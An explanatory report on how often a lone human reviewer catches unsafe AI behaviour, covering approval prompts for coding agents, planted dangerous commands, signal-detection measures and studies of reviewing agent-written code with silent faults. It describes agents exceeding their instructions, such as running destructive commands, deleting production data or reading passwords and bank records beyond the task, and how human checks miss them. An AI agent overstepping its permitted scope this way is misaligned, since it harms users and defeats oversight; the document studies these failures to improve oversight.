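# How reliably a single human reviewer catches unsafe AI behaviour

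## What a reviewer must catch and how success is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system and intervene when it produces something harmful or wrong. In much of this work, one person reviews an output or a proposed action and either accepts it or stops it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, observe that people in many fields now regard it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. However, the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that simply having a human present is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, often because the organisation has set up the role badly or the person lacks control over the system.

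A *reviewer* is a person who decides alone whether to accept or stop an AI system's output or action. A *fault* is an unsafe or incorrect output or action that the reviewer should stop. The *catch rate* is the share of faults that the reviewer stops; the rest are misses.

### Two reviewers at work

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. One example is Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a set-up in which the agent asks a software developer for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Each request is an *approval prompt*, which the developer allows or denies. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers using this set-up have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions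 a day, often in the middle of other work, and that users approve 97% of the prompts. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default on several of its plans. The developer still decides in manual mode, and when the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

A radiologist who checks an AI-generated report has a different job. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. The radiologist compares the result with the scan and can override it or change the report. The report may miss a bleed or describe one that isn't there, which can lead to unnecessary treatment. The radiologist therefore has to catch the tool's false positives as well as its misses, and a false alarm by the radiologist means rejecting a correct report.

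### Approving, watching and checking

The developer approves actions beforehand and the radiologist checks completed work. A person can also watch a system as it runs and intervene if something looks wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual labels: a human *in the loop* approves each decision, a human *on the loop* monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Developers mix these. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found them monitoring agents in real time, reviewing results afterwards, setting limits on the agent in advance, and planning the task with it. Limits and plans affect how many faults arise, so they don't count as catches.

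The share of a system's faults that a reviewer stops also depends on how many outputs they see. A reviewer may see every output or only a sample, or may step in only after an affected person contests a decision, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out at a seminar recorded in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues). A reviewer who catches 80% of the faults they see, but sees a random tenth of the outputs, stops 8% of the faults the system produces.

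How much harm a reviewer can prevent depends on when they step in. Denying an approval prompt prevents the action. A radiologist who corrects a report before anyone treats the patient also prevents the harm, so Gaube and colleagues count this as real-time oversight. With agents, the end of the task is too late to catch some faults. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents during execution, because an agent's wrong actions can be damaging or irreversible and reviewing outputs alone does not reliably reveal its errors.

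A reviewer watching a running system needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes. Watching for rare events over long periods also lowers detection, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Performance is harder to score than with approval prompts and reports, which come as separate items. A running system produces a continuous stream of activity, so the tester has to decide what counts as one opportunity to stop it, such as a step or a minute, before calculating a rate.

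### What has to go right for a catch

Gaube and colleagues break the reviewer's work into five conditions that must all hold. The relevant cue must be available, and the reviewer must detect it and interpret it correctly. A cue is any information that counts as evidence of trouble, such as a broken rule or a mismatch between the output and an outside benchmark. The reviewer must then be able to intervene, and a suitable intervention must be feasible in the situation.

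The cues a reviewer needs are often missing. An approval prompt may show a command that deletes a folder without showing that the folder holds the only copy of something. Many agents supply a *trace*, a record of their steps, but this extra material does not fully solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested traces of a computer-using agent in three user studies and found that focusing on the steps gives useful context but can also justify overreliance. The hardest case is a *silent fault*, which produces no failed test, error message or other outward sign, so the reviewer has to go looking for evidence of it.

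Reviewers who try hard can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code, some participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Others produced revealing evidence and misread it. Participants' confidence barely changed from task to task, although their detection of defects varied substantially. The study is small and covers one kind of work, but it gives good reason not to judge reviewers by their effort or confidence. It distinguishes how well people think they oversee, what they do, and whether it works, and only the last of these is a catch rate.

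A reviewer may miss a cue that is in plain view. Eye-tracking research on radiologists distinguishes three kinds of miss. In the first, the eyes never land on the abnormality. In the second, they rest on it for less than half a second and move on. In the third, the radiologist examines it properly but judges it harmless, which is a failure of interpretation. A clearer display may help with the first kind but does little for the third.

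A reviewer who recognises a fault must also be able to stop it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk. They warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections by default. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which they say can fail when, for example, a job overseeing autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward rapid acceptance. Formal authority to stop an item is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to examine it.

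The probabilities of these conditions multiply. If the cue is visible in 90% of cases, and noticing, interpreting and stopping each succeed 90% of the time at each later step, the catch rate is about 66%. That rate does not show which condition failed in the remaining cases. An error that a radiologist spots but cannot correct in the report counts as a miss, just like one that an inattentive radiologist overlooks, so anyone investigating a low catch rate has to examine each condition separately.

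### Catch rate, false alarms and base rate

A reviewer can catch every fault by stopping everything, so the catch rate should be reported with the *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly stops. The numbers of caught faults and false alarms in a day's work also depend on the *base rate*, the share of all reviewed items that are faults.

Anthropic's 97% approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions users caught. If users denied 30 of 1,000 prompts, and ten of the 1,000 were dangerous, the denials could include all ten or none. Anthropic, which was arguing for replacing the prompts, reads the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The difference is suggestive, but people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so it isn't a comparison of catch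 rates. A catch rate can't be calculated from ordinary logs, because they don't include the faults that everyone missed. Testers get around this by using *planted faults*, which are known faults placed among the real items.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Two reviewers with different catch rates may differ in skill, or only in how readily they stop an item. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate these two explanations with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions on uncertain evidence. In this framework, every item gives the reviewer some impression of trouble, weak or strong. Impressions from sound items form a bell curve around a low average, and impressions from faulty items form one around a higher average. The curves overlap because some sound items look alarming and some faulty items look innocent. The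 reviewer sets a threshold and stops any item whose impression is stronger than that.

*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, and expresses how well the reviewer tells faults from sound items however cautious they are. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the averages, and expresses how much evidence of trouble the reviewer wants before stopping an item. A higher c means a stronger leaning to accept. Both follow from the two rates:

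d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1 and z of 16% is about −1. Any spreadsheet can calculate it.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are faults, a base rate of 1%. The reviewer catches 80% of the faults and wrongly stops 5% of the other 990 actions. The reviewer therefore catches eight faults, misses two, and stops about 50 sound actions, so only about one stop in seven is right. Since z of 80% is 0.84 and z of 5% is −1.64, d′ is about 2.5 and c is about 0.4.

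The same reviewer may tire of interrupting the work and start accepting more readily. If this lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% and sensitivity stays the same, the catch rate falls to about 56%.

| Per 1,000 actions, 10 of them faults | Cautious | Accepts more readily |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 56% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Faults that pass (on average) | 2 | 4.4 |
| Sound actions stopped | about 50 | about 10 |
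| Share of stops that are right | 14% | 36% |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 95% | 99% |
| d′ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| c | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The reviewer now misses more than twice as many faults, although they can tell good actions from bad as well as before. Yet their overall accuracy has risen. Someone who approved all 1,000 actions without reading them would also score 99%, so overall accuracy is close to useless when faults are rare.

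Separating d′ from c also helps with choosing a remedy. If the prompt hides the cue, d′ is low, and telling the reviewer to be more careful only lowers c, so they will stop more faults but also many more sound actions. If d′ is good and c is high, the reviewer can see the faults but lets them through, and the causes to look for are time pressure, the downsides of stopping an action, or a belief that the system is nearly always right. The base rate also affects how often a stop is correct. If 100 of the 1,000 actions were faults, 64% of the cautious reviewer's stops would be correct, with no change in the reviewer.

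The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. Real data often depart from this, and d′ then shifts somewhat as the criterion moves. The formulas also give no finite result when someone catches everything or never raises a false alarm, because z of 100% or 0% is infinite. A common fix is to treat a perfect score on N faults as N − ½ out of N, so that ten out of ten counts as 95%, though using more test items is better.

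All these figures are for one person. A post that one person fills needs a test of one person working alone, because a panel's figures can't stand in for that person's. If three reviewers with the cautious reviewer's rates judged independently and the majority decided, they would catch about 90% of faults and stop fewer than 1% of sound actions, which gives a d′ of 3.7, higher than any of them has alone. If any one of them could stop an action, they would catch 99% of faults but also stop 14% of sound actions, so a panel's results depend heavily on its voting rule. Colleagues also aren't really independent. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case with two designated overseers and identified a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two.

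### When people dispute what counts as unsafe

All of these measures require an answer key that marks which items are faults. The key is easy to write for a command that wipes a production database, but much harder for an output that may be unfair or offensive, and people who rate AI outputs for safety often disagree. Langer and colleagues regard signal detection as straightforward for inaccurate outputs, but somebody first has to choose a standard of fairness for unfair ones.

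*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives an example from hiring. An AI system selects 30% of the female candidates and 40% of the male ones, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which signals unfairness by the system provider's standard. But if there are ten women and ten men, the system has invited three women and four men, and inviting one more woman would close the gap. A reviewer could reasonably decline to call that a fault, and it is unclear whether a reviewer employed by the company using the system must follow the provider's standard. This uncertainty also makes it hard to establish *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. A reviewer who approved the shortlist may have deferred to the system, or may have disagreed with the standard.

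One person's standards can also shift. The users in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* judged correctness by subjective criteria and changed those criteria. Research on contested judgements is at an early stage. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) says that researchers have often described judgements of discrimination in signal-detection terms and speculated about sensitivity and bias, and it presents its own empirical analysis as a first step beyond that.

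Test scores can make a disagreement about the standard look like an oversight. Suppose a reviewer notices everything in every item but considers three of the ten "faults" in the key acceptable. Their catch rate is 70%, the same as that of a reviewer who overlooked three. The organisation can reduce this problem by writing down its standard before the test and calculating d′ and c only on items where qualified judges agree. For the remaining items, the appropriate measure is the rate of agreement with a named standard. A low rate may mean that the standard needs work.

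## Catch rates when one person approves an agent's actions

Claude Code's manual mode lets the agent read and search files freely, and prompts the developer for approval only before commands and file changes. The developer can allow the action, deny it, choose "don't ask again", or write a rule that allows a whole class of commands without a prompt.

Products differ in how much their approval prompts show. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some that ask only whether to allow an action, with no context, and others that also explain the risk. A developer may see a preview of the changed lines before a file edit. Most prompts in current products, including Claude Code's by default, show a raw command on a single line, which a technical user can often judge but a non-technical user typically can't.

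Even a technical user sees the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't usefully explain what it would do to the user's files. A few reports had both problems. A catch rate covers only the actions a person is shown, so it would leave out the 80 cases where the agent could act without asking.

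### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest controlled test of approval prompts in August 2026, when it made its automated check the default. It hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its post and as paid developers in a chart caption. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

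Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's decision. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% interval about 11.6 to 15.8%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

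Anthropic ran the same commands through its classifier, the AI model that checks commands automatically, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those. Testers blocked six commands that the classifier allowed, and both missed the remaining 110.

The result is hard to dismiss because the sample is large, the testers didn't know what to look for, and the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious. Even if the true catch rate were twice as high, nearly three-quarters of those commands would have gone through. But the company was arguing for a change to its own product, and several features of the study limit how far its figure applies elsewhere.

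One limitation is that the testers had little to lose. Wiping a study environment wouldn't destroy their own work, and they might reasonably have assumed that the organisers had made it safe. They might look harder at a command that touches their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the study could have either underestimated or overestimated the catch rate.

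Each tester was also shown only one dangerous command. A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that every tester had roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing it, or that one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none. The difference matters when choosing a reviewer, but one trial per person can't reveal it. The post doesn't report how many different commands the researchers used. The 95% interval accounts for chance in who took part, but not for the choice of commands.

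The fall from 17% to 5% has a similar weakness. Each person had only one trial, so the comparison is between testers who saw the command early and testers who saw it late. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Choosing the moment at random would remove much of this doubt, but the post doesn't say whether the researchers did so. A decline within each person is still plausible, for reasons covered by research on workload and session length.

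Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so readers can't calculate d′ or c. A 13.6% catch rate could come from testers who denied 13.6% of all prompts at random, which would make d′ zero, or from testers who never denied a sound action, which would make d′ high.

The classifier's 89% also depends on the test. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The company wrote then that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

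Anthropic also examined sessions on real projects from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the automated check. However, users choose their own mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also excludes sessions that the monitoring didn't flag, so it can't provide a catch rate.

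### A browser game with frequent threats

A much less formal test gave a very different result. In a 60-second browser game, the player approves or denies a coding agent's commands, some routine and some dangerous. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught about 66% of the threats. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the game had warned players to expect them.

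Players were best at catching obviously destructive commands, missing 11.7% of them. They missed 23.8% of commands that made lasting changes to the system, 33.4% of those that sent data out or ran outside code, and 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, for example by accessing stored passwords and keys.

Players also blocked many harmless commands. They blocked a command that pointed the package installer at a company's internal server 59% of the time, the deletion of old build files, a common step before a new build, 45% of the time, and a command that freed a network port 43% of the time. These are among the commands that players most often got wrong, so these rates don't represent the average, and the write-up gives no overall false-alarm rate. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

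A perfect score is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because an average run had about ten decisions and so only three or four threats, and a middling player will sometimes catch them all by luck. The figures also count runs rather than people, and one person could play many times. Soon after the launch, a player pointed out that people could win by denying everything as fast as possible, and Wirbelwind, who made the game, changed the scoring (*Continue?*). Wirbelwind says the game isn't an academic study.

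### Why the two results differ

The gap between the testers and the players is wider for similar commands than in the headline figures, so harder commands don't seem to explain the testers' lower catch rate. Anthropic described its commands as clearly dangerous, and the closest category in the game is obviously destructive commands, of which players caught 88%.

Fatigue explains only a little of the low catch rate. A game lasts one minute and some testers saw more than 50 prompts, but even early in a session, testers caught only about 17% of unsafe actions.

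The remaining possible explanations are what people expected and what they were doing. Players knew that threats were coming, and about one in three commands was a threat, whereas testers had no warning and saw only one threat in an entire session. Players had nothing else to do, while each prompt interrupted a tester's coding. Players also lost points and were frozen for a few seconds when they made mistakes, but testers faced no consequence for approving the dangerous command. Expecting threats and being penalised for missing them both lead people to block more, which is consistent with the many safe commands that players blocked.

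Neither test varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Like the testers, a developer at work is busy and rarely sees a dangerous command, but the developer has something to lose and neither group did. The game's 66% catch rate is probably too high an estimate for developers, and 13.6% may be too low for a developer who cares about the system at risk.

### Independent experiments with a false-alarm rate

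Two smaller experiments from outside the AI companies recorded decisions on both sound actions and faults, so their results can be used to estimate sensitivity.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and had them decide on six safe and six unsafe requests. The 20 volunteers given a conventional prompt, which briefly described the action, approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests and 110 of 120 safe ones, for a catch rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 8%.

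Much of the difficulty came from how little the prompt showed. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests broke the user's instructions only in combination with earlier steps. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved recipient after adding data that the user had said must not leave. A person who sees only the last step has no sign that anything is wrong. When the prompt also showed the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of the earlier steps, the catch rate rose to 67.5%, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 39 seconds. A fourth version arranged the same facts around the consequence of the action, and the people who saw it caught 76%. With only 20 people in each group, though, the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance.

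Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who don't work in software. In an experiment with a preregistered analysis plan, 34 of them approved or denied each of 18 actions that an assistant proposed during a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and approved 94.1% of the required actions. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

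Part of that miss rate depends on which actions the study counted as excessive. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful, and 30 of the 34 participants approved it. Without that call, the catch rate is 68%. But disagreement over what counts as excessive doesn't explain all the misses. Another group first set general rules, then decided whether to approve the actions they had asked to see. They approved 24 of 56 excessive actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

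Showing people fewer prompts didn't help either. An automated filter let eight of the harmless actions through for another 44 people, so seven of the ten prompts they saw were for excessive actions. They blocked 54% of the excessive actions.

| Study | People or runs | Share of faults | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1,053 people | one per session | 13.6% | not reported | – | – |
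| Browser game | over 40,000 runs | about 34% | about 66% | no overall figure | – | – |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 people | 50% | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, with instructions and log | 20 people | 50% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people | 39% | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The values of d′ and c are calculated from each group's pooled rates. Pooling people with different thresholds usually makes d′ slightly too low.

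All of these people met far more faults than a real reviewer would. If Yan's participants kept a d′ of 1.8 but, after weeks of harmless prompts, denied only 1% of sound actions, they would catch about 30% of the faults. At the same sensitivity, a catch rate of 13.6% corresponds to denying about one sound action in 550, which is believable in a session where nearly every prompt is routine. So a strong bias toward approval could explain the low catch rate among Anthropic's testers without any loss of sensitivity. Testers who didn't read the prompts would produce the same figure, and Anthropic's data can't separate the two explanations.

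### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. That rate does not show that they behave like the testers, because an ideal reviewer would also approve every sound action. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, that reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, so users who deny 3% are stopping many actions for reasons other than danger. They may often want the task done another way.

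The approval rate also depends on which prompts reach the user. A sandbox is an isolated area in which an agent can run commands without touching the rest of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cuts the number of prompts by 84%. If a user would deny 30 of 1,000 prompts, and a sandbox removes 840 that the user would have approved, the approval rate falls from 97% to 81% even though the user's judgement hasn't changed.

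Quick approval can also be sensible. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' approval decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. Someone who approves everything in a disposable test environment may have judged the risk correctly. The researchers also warn tool-makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because those approvals may reflect fatigue.

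Users' settings are better evidence that many stop reviewing actions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands through, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. At some point 62% had switched the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Users don't decide whether to approve the individual actions that these settings let through.

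Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said that they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, so careful code review is a poor guide to how carefully someone reviews approval prompts. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

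Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much each person used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unchecked approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These are volunteers' reports of their own habits, so they don't measure catch rates. They suggest that employers shouldn't assume an experienced or security-conscious developer will read the approval prompts.

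### Interruptions

A developer who stops approving each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's usage figures from February 2026, as Blockchain News reported them, suggest that experienced users move in this direction. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (People who review agents' finished code likewise approve more of it as they gain experience, according to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026).)

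Automatic approval may have risen because users came to trust the agent more. Anthropic offers another explanation in the text that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The product asked about every action by default, so some users may have been changing the setting to suit their preferences. The interruption rate per turn is also hard to interpret. An agent that doesn't have to ask can do more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt. The rate per turn could therefore be higher even if the rate per action is lower.

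Most interruptions probably have little to do with safety. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real exchanges with coding agents, the user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent started installing software. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. An interruption rate of 9% shows that users are watching at least some of the time, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions they stop.

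*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a small experiment in which 22 people did eight tasks on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, and watched recordings of a browser agent doing eight more. They could stop the agent when they disagreed with it. People avoided 10 of the 16 designs more often when watching the agent than when working alone, and avoided two less often. Avoidance of pre-ticked boxes rose from 33% to 80%. People often stopped the task because the agent had done something unexpected, without noticing the manipulation. Several looked only at the item the agent had picked and missed the rest of the page. The agent avoided many of the designs without help, so these rates reflect its performance as well as the viewers' vigilance.

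## Catch rates when one person checks finished work

Someone who checks a finished program, report or purchase has more to read than someone who approves a single command, and the work usually looks complete. The fault may also be an omission, such as a case the program doesn't handle, and even a careful reader will miss it unless they already know what the work should contain.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. A developer wants a function that determines whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. To test it, the developer asks an AI model for an *assertion*, a line of code that raises an error if the function's answer is wrong. The model's assertion looks reasonable but has two faults. It skips pairs of equal numbers, although no two numbers could be closer.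 It also checks nothing when the function returns "no", so it can't catch a wrong "no". A careful reader could find the first fault in the code, but would have to think about what is missing to find the second.

In one experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged ten assertions, half of them incorrect, alongside a short function and its description. They rejected only 49% of the incorrect assertions (the catch rate) and 26% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate), so d′ is about 0.6 and c about 0.3. The approval-prompt experiments gave d′ values between 1.3 and 1.8. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the low figure is striking because these programmers had only about a line of code to judge and no other task. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions.

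Adding a plain-English explanation to an assertion didn't improve accuracy overall, and people who saw a poor explanation were more confident than people who saw none. Ten other programmers thought aloud as they worked, and they often compared each part of an assertion with the function's description. That method can fail when every part seems to match but the assertion still rejects a valid result.

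### Programs that pass their checks

The 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had whole functions to review. Each did six Python tasks in which a coding agent wrote the code. They could read and edit it, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and run ready-made checks. They couldn't submit the work until those checks passed, but they were warned in the instructions that passing didn't guarantee the code met every requirement.

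The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent fault, which the checks didn't detect. Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

To resolve a fault, a participant had to notice and repair it. In another four cases, participants recognised the fault but didn't fix it. A reviewer who only had to reject the program could have caught those too, which would raise the catch rate to about 45%. The paper doesn't report how often people wrongly changed correct code, so d′ and c can't be calculated.

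The catch rate varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Silent fault | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.1 | 8.7 min |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 4.1 | 7.3 min |
| Show each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 | 7.9 min |
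| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 | 6.4 min |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.8 | 10.1 min |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 | 6.1 min |

With about 12 people per task, the order in the middle of the table could be chance, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is harder to dismiss. Most people know that a refund should reduce a bill, but to find the fault in the first task, someone has to try a class that ends exactly when another begins. The researchers hadn't noticed this difference in difficulty when they piloted the tasks. With a different set of six faults, the same people could have had a much higher or lower overall catch rate.

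### Where the checking went wrong

Lack of effort explains few of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones. But in 23 cases the checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 cases participants tested something related to the requirements, and 35 of those tests produced evidence that could reveal the fault. Participants misread that evidence five times.

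The billing task shows why generic checks fail. The program ignores refunds, but a reviewer might not discover this by rerunning the supplied example, or even by running a sensible test of cancelled charges. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the fault, because the balance should be zero. The reviewer has to think of a way the program might be wrong and then choose an example that would show it.

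After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had performed. The resolution rate rose from 27.8% in the first half to 51.4% in the second. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but those checks produced revealing evidence more often (in 57% of cases, up from 42%). When they had such evidence, they recognised the fault in 19 of 20 cases, compared with 11 of 15 in the first half. This improvement in recognition remained after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks.

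The feedback may explain only part of the improvement. Every participant received it, so its effect can't be separated from that of practice. It also gave people a reason to expect more faults. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly. Average confidence on the silent faults fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. A reviewer at work may not learn about a missed fault for months, if ever, so they can't count on this kind of improvement.

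### Time spent on the task

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the fault, so the difference doesn't show that reviewers would catch more faults by spending longer on each item.

The typing records give a rough idea of how much of the extra time went on repairs. Participants weren't typing for 62% of the time on resolved tasks and 43% on missed ones. Multiplying these shares by the average times gives 6.7 minutes without typing and 4.1 with typing on resolved tasks, and 2.5 and 3.3 minutes on missed ones. So more than four of the five extra minutes passed without typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. But participants could also ask the agent to make the repair and wait for it, and the averages don't distinguish that waiting from thinking.

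The table also gives little evidence that a minimum review time would help. People spent longer on the overlapping classes than on the bills, but one of 12 found the fault in the classes, compared with nine of 12 for the bills.

How thorough people felt was slightly more informative than how confident they felt. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent fault and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the fault they resolved. A rating was informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating, because people who generally gave high ratings weren't necessarily more thorough than others.

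### After a visible failure

An obvious failure might make a reviewer more likely to catch a fault in the next item. In the same study, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The researchers suggest that the failure made people more alert and that the effect faded after one success.

This finding is tentative, partly because only six people were in the group with a correct program in between. The counts also disagree by one. The paper reports that participants resolved 40% of all silent faults that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to 13. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so one extra catch could change whether it is significant.

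Fading alertness also wouldn't fully explain the pattern. Participants resolved 39% of silent faults that came before the visible failure in a round. If a visible failure no longer had any effect, the rate should have returned to about that level, but it was 9%. The correct program may have made people complacent, or the low figure may be due to chance.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger group and found that people reacted modestly to errors. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, then asked how much they would pay to use it. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. People who had seen one error offered 27 cents on average, and people who had seen five offered 21. If the tool had kept failing at the same rate, its expected value would have been 45 cents for the first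 group and 25 for the second. People became warier after more errors, but by much less than this calculation would justify. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, so it can't show whether warier people also catch more faults.

### Judging only what the agent chose

A person who checks an agent's purchase may see only the product it bought, not the alternatives, which can narrow their attention. In the supervision experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, one participant accepted the bin bags the agent had picked, then went back to the website and realised they might be too small. Others inspected only the browser tab the agent had opened and missed manipulation in the rest. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves.

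That difference is small, and it may not be entirely due to narrowed attention. A viewer also has less reason to notice a manipulative button when the agent has already avoided it.

The agent in the recordings was OpenAI's Operator, which the researchers chose because it did best of six agents in an earlier test without supervision. In that test it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulative designs by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Viewers had their lowest avoidance rates on those five, averaging 54%, compared with 33% for people who did the same tasks themselves. Supervision seems to have helped even where the agent left the decision to the person, although only about 11 people saw each design in each condition.

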